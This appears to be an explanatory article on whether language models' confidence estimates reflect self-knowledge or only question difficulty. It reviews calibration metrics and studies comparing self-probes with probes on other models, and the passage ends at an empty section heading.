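# Whether language-model confidence estimates represent the model or only the question

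## What would it mean for a confidence estimate to be about the model?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Researchers and companies therefore want each answer to come with a confidence estimate, which is a number or category, however obtained, for how likely the answer is to be correct. A good estimate helps a user decide what to check, and lets a system decline to answer or pass the question to an expert.

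When a model attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers, roughly 80% of them often turn out to be correct. This doesn't establish that the model has some grasp of what it knows. A quizmaster could also make good estimates for a contestant he has never met, because most people can name the capital of France and few can name the capital of Burkina Faso. A model's estimate may likewise reflect only the question, or it may reflect something about this model in particular, such as what it has stored and whether it can recall it now.

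### Ways of getting an estimate

Three of the methods in use appear in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all were base models, trained only to predict text.

The simplest confidence estimate is the probability that the model gives to an answer. For example, if a model is asked who the first president of the United States was and given three lettered options, its confidence in George Washington is the probability it gives to his letter, "(B)". Without lettered options, the probability is split between "Washington", "George Washington" and every other way of writing the same answer. The largest models' probabilities closely matched their success rates when the options were lettered, though preference training (further training that rewards outputs people prefer)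 made the match worse.

For P(True), the model first answers the question freely. It then gets the question again with a proposed answer, such as "George Washington was the first president", and classifies the answer as true or false. The estimate is the probability it gives to "true". Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that their models could not distinguish their own tokens from tokens supplied by someone else. They also classed P(True) as a question about the world, because whether Washington was the first president does not depend on who proposed him.

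"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tries to measure something about the model with P(IK), short for "probability that I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model, with an extra output added, to predict that share from the question alone. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. The estimate should rise with the article, but anyone who saw the article would also have raised their estimate for almost any model.

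A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads. Training the probe doesn't change the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions such as which country the city of Hungerford is in. They recorded the activations after the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. They then subtracted the average activations for questions the model got wrong from the average for questions it got right, and used the difference as a direction. The further a new question's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

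Finally, one can ask the model for an estimate, and its stated confidence is whatever it writes in response. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a scale from 0% to 100%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Stated confidence can differ from token probabilities. In tests of preference-trained models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities.

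### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the fraction correct:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − pₖ|

Here bin k holds nₖ of the N answers, pₖ is their average confidence, and aₖ is the fraction that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so their ECE is the simple average of the ten gaps between pₖ and aₖ.

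An estimator can bring this error to zero without telling any question from any other. If a model is right 60% of the time, a fixed estimate of 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding which answers to check. What it lacks is discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and it has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Let W be the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and T the number of ties:

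AUROC = (W + ½T) / (n₊ × n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order, so it also works for a probe like the one in *No Answer Needed*, whose output is a position along a line and has no calibration to measure.

Ties between stated confidences matter because they can be common. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes tests on leading models, including GPT-5.2, in which over 75% of the confidences stated on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values.

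The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

with cᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower is better, and a constant estimate of 50% scores 0.25.

### What a good score can hide

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) so that a model would learn which questions it, in particular, can answer. In a footnote, they called the claim that this is a question about the model "subtle", because the model could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" They thought their comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data only partly addressed this concern.

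In a hypothetical test of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, models A and B each get 45 easy and 15 hard questions right, but not the same ones. An estimator based only on question difficulty gives 90% confidence to every easy question and 30% to every hard one. These estimates match both models' accuracy at each difficulty level, even though the estimator uses no information that distinguishes A from B.

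The estimator is perfectly calibrated for both models, because each answers 45 of 50 easy questions correctly (90%) and 15 of 50 hard ones (30%). It also discriminates well, with an AUROC of 0.81. Model A has 60 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The estimator ranks 1,575 of them (45 × 35) correctly, because the correct answer is to an easy question and the incorrect one is to a hard question. Another 750 are ties (45 × 5 easy pairs plus 15 × 35 hard ones) and count half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400. The calculation for model B is the same. The estimator contains no information that distinguishes A from B, yet by the usual measures it is a good estimator for each.

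The result is different on the disagreement subset, the questions that one model answers correctly and the other incorrectly. If the models' correct answers overlap as little as their totals allow, A and B disagree on 10 easy questions and 30 hard ones, and each model is right on half of each group. A's correct answers in this subset therefore consist of 5 easy and 15 hard questions, and so do its incorrect answers. Both sets have the same scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A larger overlap would shrink the subset without changing the result, because A and B have equal totals within each level of difficulty.

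Dropping the easy questions from the test has much the same effect. Every score on the 50 hard questions is 30%, so the AUROC is again 0.5. The 0.81 came from the mix of easy and hard questions that the examiner chose.

Now give A a better estimator. It splits the 50 hard questions into a group of 20, of which A gets 12 right, and a group of 30, of which A gets 3 right, and it gives them 60% and 10%. Let three of B's fifteen hard successes fall in the group of 20 and twelve in the group of 30. For model A the two estimators compare as follows:

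| Measure | Difficulty only | Finer estimator |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| AUROC, all 100 questions | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, disagreement subset | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The finer estimator captures a difference between A and B, but the calibration error is unchanged. Even perfect calibration therefore cannot show self-knowledge.

Statisticians have a name for what calibration misses here. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, imagine a cancer test that assigns a risk of 60% to a group of people, 60% of whom do have cancer. The test is calibrated. Yet everyone in one half of the group may be ill, and only 20% of those in the other half. In expectation, a Brier score splits into three parts:

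expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss measures how much the true chances vary among cases that share a score, and the irreducible loss is the randomness that no predictor can remove. If A always gives the same answer to the same question, the irreducible loss is zero, and the difficulty-only estimator's entire loss of 0.15 is grouping loss. The finer estimator reduces this by 0.03. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended this measure to language models because a perfectly calibrated score can still be far off for particular types of question.

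Real models' successes and failures overlap more than those of A and B. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and found that a pair agreed (both right or both wrong) on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So anything that predicts one model's success mostly predicts the other's. Testing on all the questions can therefore hide real self-knowledge, or make an estimator with no self-knowledge appear to have some, so the study turned to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

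Other refinements of AUROC do not show whether a model's confidence drew on the question or on the model. Liu and colleagues object that AUROC mixes the quality of a model's confidence with its ability at the task, and they favor measures from the psychology of perception that correct for ability. This correction is useful for comparing a strong model with a weak one.

### Three sources of a good estimate

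The finer estimator in the example could have made its split in more than one way. Perhaps the 20 hard questions were all about chemistry, and A was trained on a lot of chemistry. Anyone with A's past test results could have spotted that. Or perhaps something in A's activations differed when it retrieved the needed fact, and the estimator used that difference. Model-side information means facts about a particular model that bear on whether it will be right, beyond what the question shows. Both cases count, but they are very different evidence about self-knowledge.

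**Question-side information** is what any capable reader could learn from the question: its topic, format and general difficulty. This information can account for much of an estimate's accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states (activations) from early in the answer to predict whether Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs its layers repeatedly, would be right. On a set of questions built to test the role of difficulty, a baseline of token probabilities and question features scored 0.689, while the hidden states scored 0.653. Combining them scored 0.709, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden states still carried some signal when the comparison was between two answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain because it is the same for both.

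An estimator that sees the answer as well as the question can also use its knowledge of the subject to judge whether the answer is correct, without using any information about the model that produced it. P(True) allows this by design. A high P(True) for "George Washington" can come from knowledge of American history alone, and a second model with the same knowledge would also rate the answer as likely to be true.

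**A track record** is data on which questions a given model got right before. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compare using one to how human forecasters log their predictions and learn where they tend to go wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, including its own. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the trained model judged the answers of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.02, compared with 0.81 and 0.22 for the P(True) baseline. Qwen3-8B had Llama's answers, its own knowledge of the subjects and a long list of past results to work from, but no access to Llama's activations.

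Training on P(IK) gives a model the same kind of list, a track record of thirty graded answers to each of thousands of questions. The model may be learning from that record only what an outside predictor could learn from it. A trained self-predictor's good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it uses information from inside the model, until someone compares it with an outside predictor trained on the same record. The probe in *No Answer Needed* faces the same objection because it also learns from past results, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compare it with "assessors", outside predictors that learn from the same record but see only a separate model's encoding of the question.

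A model has **privileged access** when it uses its own current internal state to predict its success in a way that an outside predictor cannot match. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea the core of its definition of introspection, which is a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

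A language model's report about itself can reflect the prompt rather than the model's actual state. In June 2025, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models.

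Privileged access is always relative to what an outsider may do, so the definition's limit on the outsider's resources matters a good deal for confidence. An outsider with unlimited access to a model can ask it the same question thirty times and see how often the answers agree. If that counts as a fair method, almost nothing about a model's knowledge is private.

Researchers usually choose one or more rival models and measure the self-advantage, the margin by which a predictor built on a model's own states beats the best predictor built on another model. *Looking Inward* (2024) applied a test of this form to models' predictions of their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and took a win over a rival trained on the same facts as a sign of privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models differ in their training data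 and in what they learn easily, and that these differences may let one predict itself better than it predicts the other without any introspection. A rival that is better at reading questions can also cancel out a real advantage. A convincing test therefore needs strong rivals that learn from the same track record, and a comparison on the disagreement subset, where general difficulty can't explain a predictor's success.

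### Information about a model, and a model's view of itself

A predictor that passes every such test carries information about one particular model that no outsider can match with the same resources. The model may still not represent this information as a fact about itself.

The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained takes the target model's name as part of its input and carries a good deal of information about Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody would suggest that it represents Llama as itself. Having that information inside Llama would not automatically make it a self-representation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a language model does everything by way of its hidden states. It uses them even to classify a film review as positive, which no one calls introspection. Beyond privileged access, they also require what they call second-order computation, in which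 the model has a state about another of its states, as in "my answer was produced by guessing".

A state can track something without representing it. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little to an explanation of how it works. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. Its reports could be reliable even though nothing in the system monitors anything. An equivalent circuit for confidence would make the words "I'm not sure" more likely whenever recall produces a weak signal. This would give the model privileged access, in the sense defined above, and might make its stated confidence very accurate. A model could also work through its answer internally and base its confidence on how that went, again without representing the process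 as its own.

Singh and colleagues suggest what better evidence would look like, though they concede that philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation. A state that represented "I do not know this" should respond to many kinds of recall failure. Other parts of the network should use it as information about the model, for instance to hedge or abstain. Experimenters should also be able to separate the state from its usual cue, such as a rare name in the question, by finding questions with rare names that the model reliably gets right and questions with common names that it gets wrong.

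Few experiments on confidence are designed to meet that standard. A probe alone cannot meet it, because a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Most other tests compare how well different predictors separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. These tests mainly show whether an estimate carries information about the model, and a model could pass them all without representing itself.

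## Does a model predict its own success better than another model does?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures what one particular model knows, as they intended. They began with TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and turned the model's 30 graded answers to each question into training labels. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. They then trained the whole network, along with an extra output called a value head, to fit these labels with one number between 0 and 1 at the question's last token. The best fit for the question in this example is two thirds.

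The labels measure knowledge imperfectly. Owain Evans, who commented on a draft, gave the example of asking a model to name a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three times in four, so its label would be about 0.75 even if it did not know what "composite" means.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four kinds of question listed.

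| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The transfer from trivia to arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the difficulty of an arithmetic question is obvious from the question. Almost any model finds 36 plus 32 easier than 7,781 minus 5,071, so a predictor can rank the two without any information about the model that will answer. Calibration transferred badly. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained version gave low estimates throughout, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from a constant estimate of 50%.

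Adding text around the question also changed P(IK), as with the jump on the rodeo question, although the training questions had no such text. Across TriviaQA, shorter articles raised P(IK) more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. For math problems, a longer piece of a worked solution raised P(IK) more than a shorter piece, and a sound solution raised it more than a faulty one. A hint meant for a different problem lowered it. These changes are sensible, but as with the rodeo result, any model given the same text could make the same adjustments. They would be evidence about self-knowledge only if the text helped one model and not another, and only the first model's P(IK) went up.

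### Two models with different reading

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset. The other was trained on one pass through that dataset, mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The researchers trained each model's P(IK) on that model's own TriviaQA results and looked at the disagreement subset of the test questions.

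| Test questions | Mean estimate from A | Mean estimate from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimates averaged about six points higher on the questions only it got right than on the questions only the other model got right. If the estimates reflected only a shared scale of difficulty, both models' averages would be higher on the same group, whichever was easier. P(IK) therefore carried some information about the model itself, though the two models' scores overlapped heavily.

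The averages cannot separate privileged access from a track record, because each model had learned only from its own graded answers.

A second experiment deals with this by training both models on the same results. Kadavath and colleagues trained A and B separately to predict A's results, and did the same for B's results. The table gives AUROC, with Brier scores in brackets.

| Model that learned to predict | A's success | B's success |
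|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 (0.1491) | 0.8460 (0.1582) |
| B | 0.8631 (0.1497) | 0.8717 (0.1443) |

Both predictors in a column had the same labels, so any difference between them has to come from the models. A and B predicted A's success equally well, but B predicted its own success better than A did, by 0.026. The results were similar on the disagreement subset, and Kadavath and colleagues called them "mixed but encouraging".

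B may be better than A at predicting any model. Let d be B's general advantage over A, and let s be the advantage either model gets from predicting itself. A's measured self-advantage is then s − d, which is 0.0002 in the table, and B's is s + d, which is 0.0257. Solving these gives about 0.013 for both s and d. The estimate of s is small, comes from a single pair of closely related models, and has no margin of error, so the true value could well be zero.

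### Strangers as predictors

Xiao and colleagues ran the crossed design in 2025 with models from different companies and up to six times the size. The models gave free-form answers to MMLU questions, averaging 198 tokens, and another model with access to the correct answers graded them. The researchers then trained a predictor on about 10,000 graded examples and tested it on about 3,500 new ones. Its confidence estimate was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the target model was right. The prompt named the target, even when it was the same model as the predictor.

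In one version the predictor saw only the question, as with P(IK). In the other it also saw the target's response. These are the AUROC figures for the largest pair:

| Predictor | Target | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

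When the models could see Llama's responses, Qwen predicted Llama's success far better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to subject knowledge, since a predictor that knows the right answer can grade the response. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. The effect is clearer within Google's Gemma 3 family. The 4-billion-parameter model judged its own responses correctly 69% of the time, while the 12-billion-parameter model judged those same responses correctly 82% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter model 83%.

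A model may even be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers. If it answers wrongly because it has stored a false fact, that fact will also count in the answer's favor when the model checks it. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

The question-only version is the better test of self-knowledge because the predictor has no answer to grade. Xiao and colleagues concluded that neither model had an advantage at predicting itself. The accuracy results roughly support this, since Qwen's predictions of Llama's success were correct 78.2% of the time and Llama's own were correct 77.6% of the time. The AUROC results fit a little less well. Qwen scored higher than Llama at predicting both models, by 0.031 for Qwen's success and 0.006 for Llama's. The calculation used for A and B, which allows for one predictor's greater general skill,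 leaves a self-advantage of about 0.0125.

Two pairs of smaller models show an even smaller advantage for self-prediction. The same calculation yields 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3.1-8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B. All these values are positive, but Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.730 in one and 0.719 in the other. That difference of 0.011 between two measurements of the same quantity is larger than the advantage found for either pair.

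To test whether the training itself removes what a model can tell about its own success, Xiao and colleagues had five models without that training, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, judge themselves and each other. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model judged itself and 0.694 when it judged another. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model, and its worst result (0.794) was on itself. Mistral-7B did best on itself, though only at 0.633. General ability explains these results much better than self-knowledge does.

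### What a record of many models adds

If a predictor mostly learns from a track record, other models' records may help it too, so Xiao and colleagues trained a general predictor, a Qwen3-8B model, on the graded answers of eight models. On MMLU it beat a predictor trained only on the target's record for all eight targets, by 0.041 AUROC on average. For the target that was Qwen3-8B itself, adding the other seven models' records to its own raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.867.

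The comparison is not quite even, because the general predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained the narrower predictor for Llama3.1-8B until it stopped improving, the gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

Much of what the general predictor learned cannot have been specific to any model. It scored 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never seen, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 0.853. In another test, removing the target's name from the prompts left the predictor with only the question and the letter the target had chosen. Its AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847, though its accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%.

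The wording of a response mattered more than the model's name. For Llama3.1-8B, the general predictor's AUROC was 0.781 with only the question, 0.852 with the chosen letter added, and 0.890 with the full response. Xiao and colleagues contrast "I believe the answer is 4" with a bare "4". Such wording may well reflect something about the model's state when it answered, but once it is written, an outside predictor can use it as well as the model can.

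These results make it unlikely that the models tested predict their own success much better than other models do. They are weaker evidence against a small advantage, because nearly all of the scores cover every test question, including the many on which the models agree.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues look for an advantage in self-prediction that agreement between models might hide. They divide a model's activations into a public part, which reflects the question, and a private part, which reflects what happens inside that model, such as whether it retrieves the fact. A probe on Llama's activations can use both parts to predict Qwen's success. Llama's private part helps because the two models are usually right or wrong together, so a sign that Llama has found the answer is also a fair sign that Qwen will. This makes up for the probe's lack of access to Qwen's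 activations.

The main tests used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. For each target model, the researchers trained one probe on the target's own activations at the end of the question and others on the activations of the other two models. All the probes for a target used the same record of which questions it answered correctly. Another probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning and does not answer questions.

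Comparing a model with a predictor that sees only the input can overturn a claim of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the numerical codes for the input words matched or beat Llama.

On the full test sets, Ashuach and colleagues found little evidence that a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. In mathematics, probes on other models did as well as self-probes. On factual questions, Gemma's self-probe did better than probes on other models, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so Gemma may represent questions better.

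They then scored the same probes on the disagreement subset alone. They did not retrain the probes on this subset because the target is right on those questions exactly when the outsider is wrong, so a new probe could find the outsider's signal for its own success and reverse it.

Under this test, the self-probes performed better for all three models on all three factual datasets, by statistically significant margins. Probes that can detect nonlinear patterns gave the same result. The self-probes still had no advantage in mathematics.

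Ashuach and colleagues also added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as a fourth target and as a stronger outside model for the other three. The table gives the self-advantage in AUROC on the disagreement subset, averaged over the network's layers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Target | Mintaka (factual) | TriviaQA (factual) | HotPotQA (factual) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
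| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

The finding holds for a 32-billion-parameter model on two of the three factual datasets. On the third, Mintaka, the larger model shows no self-advantage, and adding it to the outside models leaves only Llama's self-advantage significant. The second mathematical dataset, GSM1K, is too small to support strong conclusions, with only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of the original models.

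Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the outside probe's distance from a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

share closed = (self − outside) / (1 − outside)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, which together imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the self-probe. The same calculation gives the factual self-probes in the table AUROCs from just under 0.5 to about 0.57. The three smaller models do somewhat better at the best layers, with advantages of 0.03 to 0.08 and self-probe scores of roughly 0.53 to 0.59. On this evidence the self-advantage is real, but a self-probe that scores 0.55 is close to guessing on the questions where self-knowledge would be most useful.

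Other evidence also suggests that a model's activations encode its own chance of success less strongly than general difficulty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict both how hard people find a question and how often the model answers it correctly. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

The depth at which the self-probe's advantage appears hints at its source. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and the early ones mostly register the words and grammar of the question, which every model sees. The self-probe had no advantage in these early layers. Its advantage became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, between a quarter and two fifths of the way up, and grew toward the top. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the retrieval of stored facts, which differ from model to model. The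 pattern is consistent with that explanation, but they did not alter the activations to see whether the model's success would change. In mathematics, the self-probe had no consistent advantage at any depth.

### Is the outside probe handicapped?

The way the disagreement subset is selected may lower the outside probe's score. The subset contains only questions that exactly one of Llama and Qwen gets right, so every question Llama gets wrong is one Qwen gets right, and vice versa. Suppose a signal in Llama's activations ranks the questions Llama gets right above the ones Llama gets wrong 60% of the time. The same signal then ranks the questions Qwen gets right above the ones Qwen gets wrong only 40% of the time.

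A probe trained on all the questions to predict Qwen's success will give Llama's signal a positive weight, because the two models usually agree. On the questions where they disagree, this weight pushes the probe's score below chance. Qwen's self-probe could then beat it by scoring exactly 0.5, without any information about Qwen.

Ashuach and colleagues answer a different objection, that self-probes might benefit from something unusual about the questions on which the models' results differ, since these tend to lie near the limit of what each model knows. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes' performance fell much more. This reply does not rule out the handicap, which would also cause a larger drop for the outside probes.

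The null result in mathematics is a better answer. The researchers selected and scored the mathematical disagreements in the same way, and the self-probes gained nothing, so selection alone cannot create an advantage. The handicap can arise only if the outsider's activations contain a signal about the outsider's own success. The factual gap is therefore evidence of model-side information, which may be in the target, the outsider or both.

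The handicap casts doubt on the size of the gap. In the example, if Qwen also has a signal that is right 60% of the time, the two probes score 0.6 and 0.4. Half of the difference comes from Qwen's signal and half from Llama's signal pointing the wrong way. The true advantage of access to the target could be as little as half the measured gap, which is already small.

Mathematics is also an imperfect control. The models had at most 32 tokens for a factual answer and up to 2,048 for a worked solution, and the probes used activations from before the model began either. Success on a long problem may depend on errors the model makes later, while writing the solution. The null result shows that activations at the end of the question hold no private information about success in mathematics, but not whether activations halfway through the solution do.

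Comparing self-probes with a probe on the embedding model avoids the handicap, because the embedding model answers no questions and so has no successes of its own to mislead a probe. The self-probes did slightly better than the embedding probe on the full factual test sets, but not in mathematics. The two domains therefore differ in the same way even without selecting disagreements. However, an embedding model may represent less about a factual question than a model that can answer it, which would also give the self-probe a lead.

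### Later tests

Later studies have applied the crossed design to predictions of behavior in general. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. A model trained on the other's behavior predicted it as well as the other model did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw a summary of their past results and then forecast how often they would show various behaviors. Their forecasts correlated with the actual rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same histories, reached 0.28.

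*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning what they tend to do in a given situation. The disagreement matters less for confidence than it might seem, because a model could predict its own answer perfectly and still fail to predict whether that answer is right.

Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, went back to P(IK) and asked what the training teaches. They trained ten open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and compared the resulting confidence with two quantities. The first was accuracy, the probability the model gives to the correct option. The second was consistency, which measures how far the model concentrates its probability on any one option, right or wrong:

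consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that puts 95% on a wrong option has high consistency and almost no accuracy.

Across all ten models, the trained confidence shifted from tracking accuracy toward tracking consistency as the questions became less like the training data. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties absent from training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model gave high confidence to many questions that it reliably got wrong.

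Yax and colleagues compare the first pattern to an outside observer who learns from a model's track record where it does well. They regard the second as first-person, because the model uses how settled its own answer is. This would help explain why P(IK) can transfer to new subjects. But a model's consistency gives it privileged information only if another model's consistency on the same questions is a worse predictor of its success, and their main experiments compare accuracy with consistency, not one model with another.

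In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) made the same kind of comparison on much newer models. They tested 27 open models of 2 to 31 billion parameters that take both images and text, and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They looked at kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading text in an image, rather than single questions.

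Here too, difficulty is mostly shared across models. The other models' average accuracy identifies the harder of two kinds of task 94% of the time. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran, 2026) found a similar pattern in text, where 20 frontier models' yes-or-no confidence about recalling facts mostly followed one common scale of difficulty.

To remove the shared part, Kim and Moon fit a line that predicts a model's accuracy on each of 11 kinds of task from the other models' average. The gaps between the model's actual accuracy and the line show where it is unusually strong or weak. They did the same with the model's confidence estimates and correlated the two sets of gaps. Estimates that reflect only general difficulty, or only the model's overall level, give a correlation of zero.

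They then trained three models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on kinds of tasks left out of the training. Each was trained once on its own record and once on another model's. The models had overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and training on their own records reduced the error to about 2 points or less. But this training did not teach them their particular weaknesses, since none of the three gained reliably more from its own record than from another's. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the leftover correlation rose from about zero to 0.36 after training on its own record, and to 0.40 after training on the record of a model with nearly opposite strengths.

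The probabilities that models gave to their own answers did better. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged those probabilities. The leftover correlation averaged 0.26 across 26 open models (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34) and was positive for 23 of them. It was −0.01 when they used other models' answer probabilities on the same questions. When Kim and Moon used every question of each kind, the correlation was 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

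This is a clearer self-advantage than any in the earlier experiments, and two recent proprietary models also show it. But the test was easier, because the outsiders were other models' raw probabilities, not predictors that had learned from the target's past results. A predictor could learn a good deal about the target's weaknesses from a few graded answers of each kind. Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can also do the averaging, so the signal is not available only to the model. The models' stated confidence reflected little of this signal. When the open models were asked right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, their stated confidences had a leftover correlation of only 0.13.

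## What do probes on a model's activations detect?

Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe on a model's own activations is only slightly better at predicting the model's success than a probe on another model's activations. Yet a single probe often reaches an AUROC of 0.8 or more. The activations at the end of a question hold much of what the model has computed about it, such as its topic, its format and how familiar its subject is. They may also hold signs that the model has found the answer. Training fits the probe to whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC does not show which of these features it uses.

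### How to train a probe

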